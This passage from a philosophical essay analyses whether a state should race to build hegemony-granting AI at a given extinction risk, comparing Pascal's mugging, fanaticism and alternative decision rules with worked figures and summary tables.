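| 0.999999 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 billion |

If the risk of extinction is 0.2 and a state is sure to dominate if it survives, its chance of success is 0.8. One can object that its leaders value hegemony too highly or have no right to endanger everyone else, but not that they are relying on a tiny probability. The same holds at a risk of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of success. Calling either gamble a mugging is a mistake that Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, noticed in conversations about cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival. People hear that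 the payoff would be huge, assume that the argument relies on a tiny probability, and dismiss it without asking what the probability is.

Most of the earlier estimates of the danger fall in this part of the table or below it, and even Williams's 70% leaves a 30% chance of survival.

At a 0.99 risk of extinction, the gamble resembles Pascal's mugging more closely, but the comparison is still misleading. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis 2022) says that a probability of one in a hundred is definitely too large to count as Pascalian. A dying patient might reasonably accept an operation with a 1% chance of success. The state's choice is alarming because humanity, unlike that patient, was expected to survive without the gamble.

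If the risk of extinction is 0.999999, the chance of success is one in a million. Lewis suggests one in a million as a very cautious threshold, above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging, and considers one in 10 billion reasonably Pascalian. Airlines train pilots to handle engine failures, although these cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such a collision is roughly one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

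But in Lewis's examples, people give up something small to reduce a small risk. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10. The prize is a million times as valuable as the payment, which seems sensible because the payment is so small. In the race, everyone's survival is at stake. No one has experience with a prize a million times as valuable as that, so we have no similar choices to check the valuation against. The last row resembles the mugging as much because of the size of the prize it requires as because of its odds.

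A tiny w can make the gamble Pascalian even when extinction is unlikely. Suppose p is 0.2, the chance of dominance, w, is one in a million, and a state that survives without dominating is no worse off than if it had held back. The full condition for racing then requires h to exceed 250,001. Someone who was almost convinced by Fearon's argument that AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, but still wanted to race because the prize was so great, would be reasoning as Pascal does, even though everyone would most likely survive.

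A choice can also resemble Pascal's mugging when no outcome is improbable. Tarsney points out that most real decisions change probabilities that are already substantial. Suppose a state has roughly an even chance of a prize worth a million units. It can either take a sure gain of 1 unit or raise its chance of the prize by two in a million, which is worth 2 units in expectation. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to prefer a tiny chance of a vast prize will also find it fanatical to prefer a tiny increase in that chance. An official who approves one more data centre in a race already under way may face a choice like this. But a leader deciding whether to start a race with a 20% or 50% risk of extinction does not, because racing would change the chances of hegemony and extinction by tens of percentage points.

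By Yudkowsky's standard, hardly any gamble for hegemony would count as a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he regrets inventing the term, because people had begun to use it for any high-stakes request that made them uneasy. The problem he meant arises only when the stakes can grow far faster than exponentially. He thinks even Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days are too few, since he would readily give a stranger's claim to magical powers a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸. He also sees no difficulty for decision theory in stakes of about 10⁸⁰, the number of atoms in the observable universe, so even the conquest of every reachable galaxy would be too small a prize to create the problem.

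### Whose word is the prize?

Pascal's mugging is suspicious partly because the odds are low, and partly because Pascal has only the mugger's word for the size of the reward and the mugger wants his wallet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as resting on the belief that AI will provide a decisive strategic advantage. Some of the people who encourage that belief, such as Andreessen and Amodei, would profit from it. Their interests don't make their claims false, but a government should want evidence from people who have less to gain.

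A government can obtain some of that evidence. It can test whether an AI system finds flaws in military software, and ask its own officers whether a rival's submarines would survive an attack. The results bear on w, the chance of dominance. But h depends heavily on claims that nobody can test, such as whether hegemony would last a million years or whether life under it would be ten times as good. The leaders have to judge for themselves how much they would value a given outcome, but they depend on others to describe what it would be.

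An adviser can also raise h by describing life under a rival as ever closer in value to extinction. This is a threat, like the one Yudkowsky's original mugger made. These claims need as much checking as claims about how good one's own rule would be.

Unlike the mugger, advisers would die too if the gamble failed. This gives them a reason to be honest about the danger, though a weak one if they expect somebody to build the technology anyway.

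In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek offers a way to separate muggings from ordinary long shots. In his first case, a shifty man asks for some pocket change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In his second, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children offers, for the same pocket change, to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have equal expected value, yet he would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer. Snow in Los Angeles would surprise him, but a working spell would overturn his whole understanding of the world. He argues that people may ignore possibilities that could come true only under theories they scarcely believe.

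AI-enabled dominance is more like the snow. It requires no new laws of nature, and many experts expect something like it, so even a sceptic who considers it very unlikely can't dismiss it as outlandish. Unlimited resources, by contrast, would contradict known physics. Kaczmarek says the mugger's weapon is the freedom to keep enlarging the reward until it makes up for its implausibility. A leader can watch for the same move. If someone questions whether AI could disarm a nuclear power and an adviser answers that the winner would inherit the galaxy, the adviser has raised h without addressing w.

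### Should belief fall as the prize grows?

Before the mugger mentions magic, Bostrom's Pascal has a sensible reason not to be swayed by larger promises. He puts the chance that the mugger will return with 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, but the chance of 20,000 livres much lower, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the promised amount grows, promising more never improves the offer.

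Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue to test this reply. Pascal puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1/[10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]. The expected gain is then less than a millionth of a day for any x, so he keeps his wallet. The mugger then introduces a boss and says that if he is going to promise x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal had assumed that the chance of a promise of x days was 1/2ˣ, and the colleagues exactly offset this. Each possible long promise now adds almost a millionth of a day to the expected gain. There are infinitely many possible promises, so the total is infinite, and it stays infinite when Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for his doubts about the boss. He can escape by choosing a probability that falls much faster as x grows, but the mugger objects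 that Pascal's only reason for the new formula is that it saves his wallet.

A simple calculation applies the reply to the race. Suppose that a racer who survives has a chance w = 2/h of winning a prize worth h, and that surviving without the prize is worth nothing. If p is the risk of extinction, racing is worth (1 − p) × (2/h) × h, or 2(1 − p), so h cancels out. If not racing is worth 1, the break-even risk is 50% whether the prize is worth 2, 100 or a million.

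A mugger can name a large number just as easily as a small one, which is why larger promises deserve less trust. A larger hegemony is less likely for a different reason: more things have to go right. A state that wants to rule for a million years must first win control, then avoid coups and civil wars and keep its AI obedient throughout. So w should fall as h rises, but not necessarily as fast. If the prize is a galaxy worth 100 billion solar systems, it would be strange to believe that a secure world government had less than one chance in 100 billion of settling it. The better answer, as before, is that a state that waits could settle the galaxy too.

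Katzke and Futerman link dominance to danger, which is a more convincing reason to expect the odds to worsen as the prize grows. In the earlier example of two possible worlds, strong AI offered a far larger prize than weak AI, but its higher risk of extinction cancelled almost all of the advantage. This link depends on how AI works rather than on anyone's honesty, so evidence could confirm or refute it.

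Yudkowsky discusses a stricter rule, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, that sets the initial probability of being able to decide the fate of N people at roughly 1/N, because very few people could ever be in such a position. The rule defeats the mugger, but it also means that if he promised to save enough people, no evidence could make his promise believable, even if he tore open the sky and showed everyone the machine. *Thresholds for Pascal’s Mugging* (2025) suggests that we may just have to accept this. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, adds that penalising large stakes doesn't rule out every long-shot gamble, and that evidence can sometimes overcome the penalty.

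Evidence easily overcomes the low initial probability that Hanson's rule assigns at the scale of real hegemony. Yudkowsky applies the rule to the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, supposing that they decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. The initial probability of being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send our brains around a million bits a second, so looking around a room on Earth is enough. A government therefore can't use Hanson's rule to dismiss the claim that its decisions about AI will shape the whole future.

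### Do opposite outcomes cancel?

The classic objection to Pascal's original wager is that other gods might punish people for believing in the Christian one. Hiller and Hasan develop a "many muggers" version for Pascal's mugging. A mysterious stranger points out that somebody else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the mugger. Pascal has no reason to think this any less likely than the mugger's story. He considered only the mugger's story because the mugger mentioned it, and the two possibilities cancel out once he counts both.

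Hiller and Hasan don't propose ignoring all small probabilities. A single car journey has only a slight chance of worsening climate change, but that chance is greater than its chance of improving it, so the two don't cancel out. They also treat the mugger's request for a wallet as strong evidence that he lacks the unlimited powers he claims, because someone with those powers would have little need to ask for it.

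Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the opposing probabilities cancel, because they would have to match exactly. With 3^^^3 lives at stake, the slightest mismatch would outweigh everything else. The prizes in a race are far smaller, so a rough match is enough. If hegemony is worth 2 million and the chance of it is one in a million, a 1% mismatch between the opposing chances changes the expected value by only 0.02, compared with a value of 1 for survival.

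The reply works quite well at extreme risks. Suppose that p is 0.999999 and h is 2 million, so racing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 1. A leader who considers one-in-a-million outcomes of racing should also consider any that might follow from waiting. A rival might build a benevolent AI that gives everyone an equally good future, or a safe design might appear unexpectedly. If such outcomes have the same one-in-a-million chance and the same value, holding back is worth about 3 and the state should wait. Strictly, the survival baseline should have included these outcomes from the start, and leaving them out made the leader's h too high.

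The reply fails at moderate risks. If p is 0.5 and h is 3, racing is worth 1.5. The state would need a 25% chance of gaining the same hegemony by waiting for holding back to be worth as much. It could have that chance, particularly if it can build AI later and more safely, but this is a substantial forecast that needs its own evidence. A state that builds advanced AI is more likely to dominate through AI than one that doesn't.

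The argument from the mugger's request is also weak here. An AI company needs money, chips and electricity whether or not its product will lead to world domination, so its requests for them reveal little about whether its claims are true.

### When fanaticism forbids the race

Fanatical reasoning can also count against racing. Tarsney distinguishes a negative form of fanaticism, in which an agent accepts a certain bad outcome to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible one. If holding back were perfectly safe, someone who values humanity's future highly enough would refuse to race at any extinction risk above zero.

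The numbers can be as extreme as those in Pascal's mugging. Tarsney quotes an argument in which Bostrom assumes 10⁵² possible future lives and gives that figure only a 1% chance of being correct. On those assumptions, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. If a successful race were worth as much as another eight billion lives, and extinction cost 10⁵², the break-even risk, W/(W + D), would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴³. By that standard, the limit of three in a million attributed to Compton would be recklessly high.

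This result assumes that hegemony would benefit only the present generation. If hegemony also made every later century better, the limit would be far higher, as in the earlier calculation for future generations.

Negative fanaticism does not always favour restraint either. If the loss from extinction is so great that nothing else matters, h is practically 1 and the condition for racing becomes p < q. The state should then choose the option with the lower extinction risk, no matter how small the difference or who ends up ruling. If racing carried a 30% risk and holding back a 30.0001% risk, the state would have to race.

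## Which decision rules refuse the gamble, and at what cost?

Depending on the utilities, expected-utility reasoning can recommend a race that will almost certainly kill everyone or forbid one that carries almost no risk. Anyone who rejects these conclusions needs another decision rule, or at least a limit on the utilities. Philosophers have proposed several options. Some don't change the verdict on a gamble at even odds, and all have drawbacks.

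### A chain of small trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years with probability 0.999². After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

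Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory is fanatical, or nearly so. A timid theory sometimes lets us turn down any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a slight fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

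The proof follows the same steps as the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability. A finite number of slight reductions can lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, the final gamble ranks above the initial sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

The same chain leads to the race for hegemony. Start with humanity's certain survival, and let each trade cut the chance of survival by a hundredth of its current value while doubling the number of good lives that people will ever live. (We measure the prize in lives because h already reflects which trades a leader would accept.)

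| Trades accepted | Extinction risk | Good lives, as a multiple of those without the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1,024 |
| 69 | 50% | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 459 | 99% | 10¹³⁸ |

If every good life adds the same value, each trade multiplies the expected value by 1.98, so a leader who maximises expected value accepts every trade. A leader can avoid this only by reaching a point where no prize justifies slightly more risk, or by giving up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas do not pursue the second option. The usual objection to it is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with.

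Three gambles help to compare the rules. In the first, racing carries a 50% risk of extinction for a prize worth 3 times as much as ordinary survival. In the second, the risk is 99% and the prize is worth 150 times as much. In the third, the risk is 99.9999% and the prize is worth 1.5 million times as much. In each, holding back is safe, and a racer who survives is certain to dominate. Racing always has an expected value of 1.5, against 1 for holding back, so a leader who maximises expected value would race in all three.

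### A ceiling on utility

The simplest way to stop the trades is to let additional lives add less and less utility, so that the total never reaches some ceiling. Suppose a prize of x times as many good lives has value h = 5x/(x + 4). Ordinary survival then has a value of 1, and h stays below 5 for any prize, so the break-even risk, 1 − 1/h, stays below 80%. A leader with this utility function stops after eight trades in the chain, at an extinction risk of 7.7%. The ninth would double the number of lives again, but would add too little utility to justify another 0.9 percentage points of risk.

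At a 50% risk, this leader races only if h is above 2, which takes 2.7 times as many lives. The first gamble offers 3 times as many, so the leader races. At a 99% risk, h would have to be above 100, and no prize raises it that far, so the leader always refuses. The leader would also refuse every prize at even odds if the ceiling on h were 2 or lower. Jones's figures put it that low for consumption, but such a ceiling is harder to defend for lives, which total utilitarians value without limit.

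Near the ceiling, a leader passes up huge gains to avoid tiny risks. If humanity were already sure of a thousand times as many good lives, this leader would refuse an extinction risk above 0.4% for any further improvement. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which caution can't justify passing up such a gain. One coin toss brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

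Another of their objections is that a ceiling makes our choices depend on distant events we cannot affect. The formula above shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the leader counts good lives everywhere and learns that remote galaxies have already held a thousand times as many good lives as humanity will have without the gamble. Ordinary survival and hegemony then both add very little utility, but hegemony in the second gamble adds about 131 times as much as survival, so the leader, who had refused every prize at a 99% risk, should now race.

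In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes a version that avoids this problem. It gives nearby and distant events separate utilities, each with its own ceiling, and adds the two. Distant lives then have no effect on the leader's choice. But if distant galaxies are close to their ceiling, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here, even if the lives in both places are equally good.

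A ceiling on utility doesn't eliminate every choice that looks fanatical. Tarsney notes that if the future will very probably go well, the world is likely to end up near the ceiling, where further benefits add almost nothing. Someone with bounded utility may then prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton would keep unlimited prizes but ignore chances below some cut-off. Monton named the approach "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who recommended it in a letter of 1714. It gives a reason to refuse Pascal's mugger, but it makes little difference in most versions of the race. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, the leader still races in the first two gambles, because only the third has a chance of success below the cut-off. In the chain of trades,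 the leader accepts 1,145 trades before stopping at an extinction risk of almost 99.999%.

Raising the cut-off above 1% would rule out the second gamble, but the leader would then also ignore a 1% risk of extinction and might race for a trivial gain. Even the lower cut-off has this problem. A one-in-100,000 risk of killing everyone amounts to about 80,000 expected deaths, and taking about 70,000 such gambles would carry a total extinction risk of about 50%.

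Ignoring small probabilities also makes the decision depend on how outcomes are counted. Hegemony could unfold in millions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, and a leader who ignored them one by one would ignore hegemony altogether. Beckstead and Thomas suggest avoiding this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. But the cut-off still matters too much. Under their rule, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. A defender can reply that the cut-off is vague, as the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable long shots seems to be. That makes it less arbitrary, but it doesn't help a leader whose gamble falls near it.

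A cut-off also doesn't address the small changes in middling probabilities that Tarsney finds just as troubling. He describes a stricter rule that ignores these as well, and shows that it leads to circular preferences. Suppose there are 100 equally likely scenarios, each with a score of 101. A change adds 1 to every score and then takes 101 from one of them. Someone who ignores 1% differences approves, because 99 scenarios improve. They approve each further change for the same reason, with a different scenario losing 101 each time. After 100 changes, every scenario has gained 100 and lost 101, so all are worse than at the start.

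### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates how much people value an outcome from how they feel about risk. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a function r converts each probability into a weight, leaving 0 and 1 unchanged. The calculation begins with the utility of the worst outcome, since the leader is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far. For the race, the worst outcome is extinction, at 0, and the only step up is to hegemony. Racing is therefore worth r(1 − p)h, and it beats safe survival when

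h > 1/r(1 − p).

A cautious leader might use r(x) = x². At a 50% risk of extinction, r is 0.25, so h must be above 4, compared with 2 under the ordinary rule. At 99%, r is 0.0001, so h must be above 10,000 instead of 100. The leader therefore refuses all three gambles. The break-even risk is 1 − 1/√h, so a leader with an h of 10 would accept a risk of up to 68% instead of 90%. If holding back carries an extinction risk q, the condition becomes h > (1 − q)²/(1 − p)². With a q of 20%, h must be above 2.56 at a 50% risk, compared with 1.6 under the ordinary rule.

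Buchak's theory requires a larger h to justify the gamble, but however small r(1 − p) is, a large enough h makes up for it. On the chain, each trade multiplies the risk-weighted value by 1.96 instead of 1.98, so the cautious leader still accepts every one. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that even extreme risk aversion of this kind doesn't prevent recklessness unless utility also has a ceiling.

A second objection is that the rule can make a leader's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a scientific breakthrough will soon give the state hegemony at no risk, and the leader must plan now for what to do if it doesn't. Let h be 3. Planning to race gives a 75% chance of hegemony overall and a 25% chance of extinction, which is worth 0.75² × 3, or 1.69. Planning to hold back gives an even chance of hegemony or ordinary survival, which is worth 1 + (0.5² × 2), or 1.5.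 The leader therefore plans to race. But if the breakthrough doesn't come, racing is worth only 0.75 and holding back is worth 1, so the leader abandons the plan.

This breaks the sure-thing principle. The two plans have the same result if the breakthrough comes, so only what happens without it should decide between them. Russell observes that avoiding information can be worthwhile under theories that break the principle. A defender of Buchak can reply that the two decisions differ, because the overall risk of extinction from racing is 25% when the leader makes the plan and 50% when the time comes to carry it out.

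### Survival before everything else

Some people would not risk humanity's survival for any prize. They reject the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale. If someone prefers hegemony to survival and survival to extinction, the axiom requires that some lottery between hegemony and extinction be exactly as good as certain survival. A leader who gives survival absolute priority compares extinction risks first and considers everything else only to break ties. For this leader, no such lottery exists, so h cannot be assigned a value.

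When holding back is safe, the leader refuses to race whether the risk of extinction is 99%, 50% or one in 10³⁰, however large the prize. This is the most extreme form of timidity in the trilemma, because the leader refuses even the first trade.

A rule that gives survival absolute priority would, if applied consistently, make ordinary life impossible. Russell describes a woman, Kayla, who has a cough, probably from an allergy, and misses her mother's birthday to avoid the risk of giving her grandfather Covid-19. Many people would agree with her. But under this rule, she would also have to stay at home if there were one chance in 10³⁰ that her cough was the start of a pandemic that would kill everyone. Two options almost never carry exactly the same extinction risk, so she could hardly ever consider anything else she valued.

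Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar obsession with infinite rewards. They imagine that our descendants could build a magnificent society but instead devote nearly all their resources to seeking an infinite good that they are almost certain is impossible. A government that gave survival absolute priority would likewise keep putting resources into ever smaller reductions in risk.

One reply is that both choices carry tiny risks. If Kayla skips the party, she might miss meeting someone who would go on to prevent a pandemic. But her decision would then depend on which of two unknowably small risks was larger.

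A more practical reply is to give survival priority only when the extinction risk exceeds a limit, such as 1%. Kayla could go to the party, and the leader would still refuse all three gambles. But no prize could then justify a 1.01% risk, even though a modest one might justify 0.99%. About 70 gambles just under the limit would also bring the total risk to 50%. Limiting the total risk over a century would prevent that, but governments would have to agree on how to divide the permitted risk.

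### Ruling out only what is clearly worse

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) begins with a much weaker requirement, suggesting that rationality forbids only stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the first gamble, holding back is more likely to reach a value of 1 and racing is more likely to reach a value of 3, so neither dominates. The same is true at a 99% risk. Under this rule, a leader may race or hold back in any of the three gambles.

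Stochastic dominance alone is far too permissive. It lets a leader accept a 99% risk of extinction for a prize 1% better than survival, because only racing offers any chance of that prize. But someone who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about parts they cannot affect, such as life in the past or in other galaxies. Tarsney proves that with enough of this background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value becomes stochastically dominant. Much more uncertainty is needed when that option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

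We can work out how much uncertainty the three gambles require. Suppose the leader's error about the background value follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharper peak and thicker tails than the bell curve. Let s be the average size of the error, measured in units of the difference between survival and extinction. Racing then dominates when

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−h/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/s).

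The minimum s is 2.1 for the first gamble, about 170 for the second and about 1.7 million for the third. An impartial leader who doesn't know whether other civilisations fill the universe could easily have an s above 2.1 and would then be required to race at even odds. A leader who cares only about their own state has much less background uncertainty and would remain free to refuse.

Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because it doesn't rank the reckless gamble below the safe option. Tarsney considers this an advantage, since he thinks most of us see such long shots as optional rather than irrational. When a leader could risk everything for a prize 1% better than survival, even slight background uncertainty makes holding back dominant.

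### The case for accepting fanaticism

It is odd that uncertainty about distant galaxies can determine whether a state on Earth must race. Wilkinson turns this oddity into an argument for fanaticism, using the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little, as the source of uncertainty. His argument also applies to much milder gambles than his. Imagine a leader who would refuse the first gamble whatever they learned about how well people lived in the Indus Valley. If the leader is uncertain enough about those lives, racing dominates, so they have to race. Yet they know that years of archaeology would reverse this decision, whatever the archaeologists found. Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is less absurd, since it avoids the conflict by approving of the risky option from the start.

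Russell replies that the principle behind this argument also counts against fanaticism. The principle is that if A would not be better than B on any possible answer to a question, A is not better while the question remains open. Consider a lottery that pays 2 with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value would prefer a ticket to any prize it could pay. Suppose a second, independent lottery has the same odds but slightly larger prizes. A ticket for the second lottery is clearly better. But whatever that ticket turned out to pay, its owner would rather have an unused ticket for the first lottery, so the second ticket is not better by Wilkinson's principle. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory allows lotteries like these, even if it doesn't use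 expected utility.

Beckstead and Thomas's objection about distant galaxies runs into similar trouble. It relies on the idea that when we compare two options here, we can ignore whatever is the same elsewhere. Russell tests this idea with lotteries that create happy people. Lottery W creates two people if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but create one person fewer each time, so both are worse than W. If we can ignore distant lives, W here and a copy of W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But Russell uses an extra coin to arrange X and Y so that whenever one creates a single person, the other makes up the difference, and together they always create as many people as the two copies of W.

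A defender of fanaticism could restrict these principles to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell shows that, with some further assumptions, the restricted principles still support fanaticism. But he sees little reason to trust them in finite cases if the ideas behind them fail in infinite ones. He doesn't settle the question and writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange". These paradoxes depend on prizes that can grow without limit, so they don't count against a leader who races at even odds for a prize worth 3.

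Fanaticism is also hard to avoid if we are unsure which theory of value is right. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who also applies expected utility to that uncertainty must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. Suppose a leader gives 99% credence to the utility function with a ceiling of 5 and 1% to the view that every life counts equally, with ordinary survival worth 1 on both. At a 99% risk of extinction, the leader should now race for any prize above about 9,500 times as many lives, even though the theory they give 99% credence forbids racing however large the prize. They could avoid this by following only the theory they find most probable, but then a small shift in their credences could reverse a decision about everyone's survival.

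### The three gambles compared

The last column gives the highest extinction risk that any prize could justify under each rule. It assumes that holding back is safe and that nothing elsewhere affects the choice, unless stated otherwise.

| Rule | 50% risk, prize of 3 | 99% risk, prize of 150 | 99.9999% risk, prize of 1.5 million | Highest risk that some prize could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
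| Expected value without a ceiling | Race | Race | Race | Anything below 100% |
| Utility with a ceiling of 5 | Race | Hold back | Hold back | Just under 80% |
| Utility with a ceiling of 2 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | Just under 50% |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 100,000 | Race | Race | Hold back | 99.999% |
| Buchak's rule with r(x) = x² | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | Anything below 100% |
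| Absolute priority for survival | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | None |
| Stochastic dominance, no background uncertainty | Either | Either | Either | Anything below 100% |
| Stochastic dominance, average background error of 10 | Race | Either | Either | Anything below 100% |
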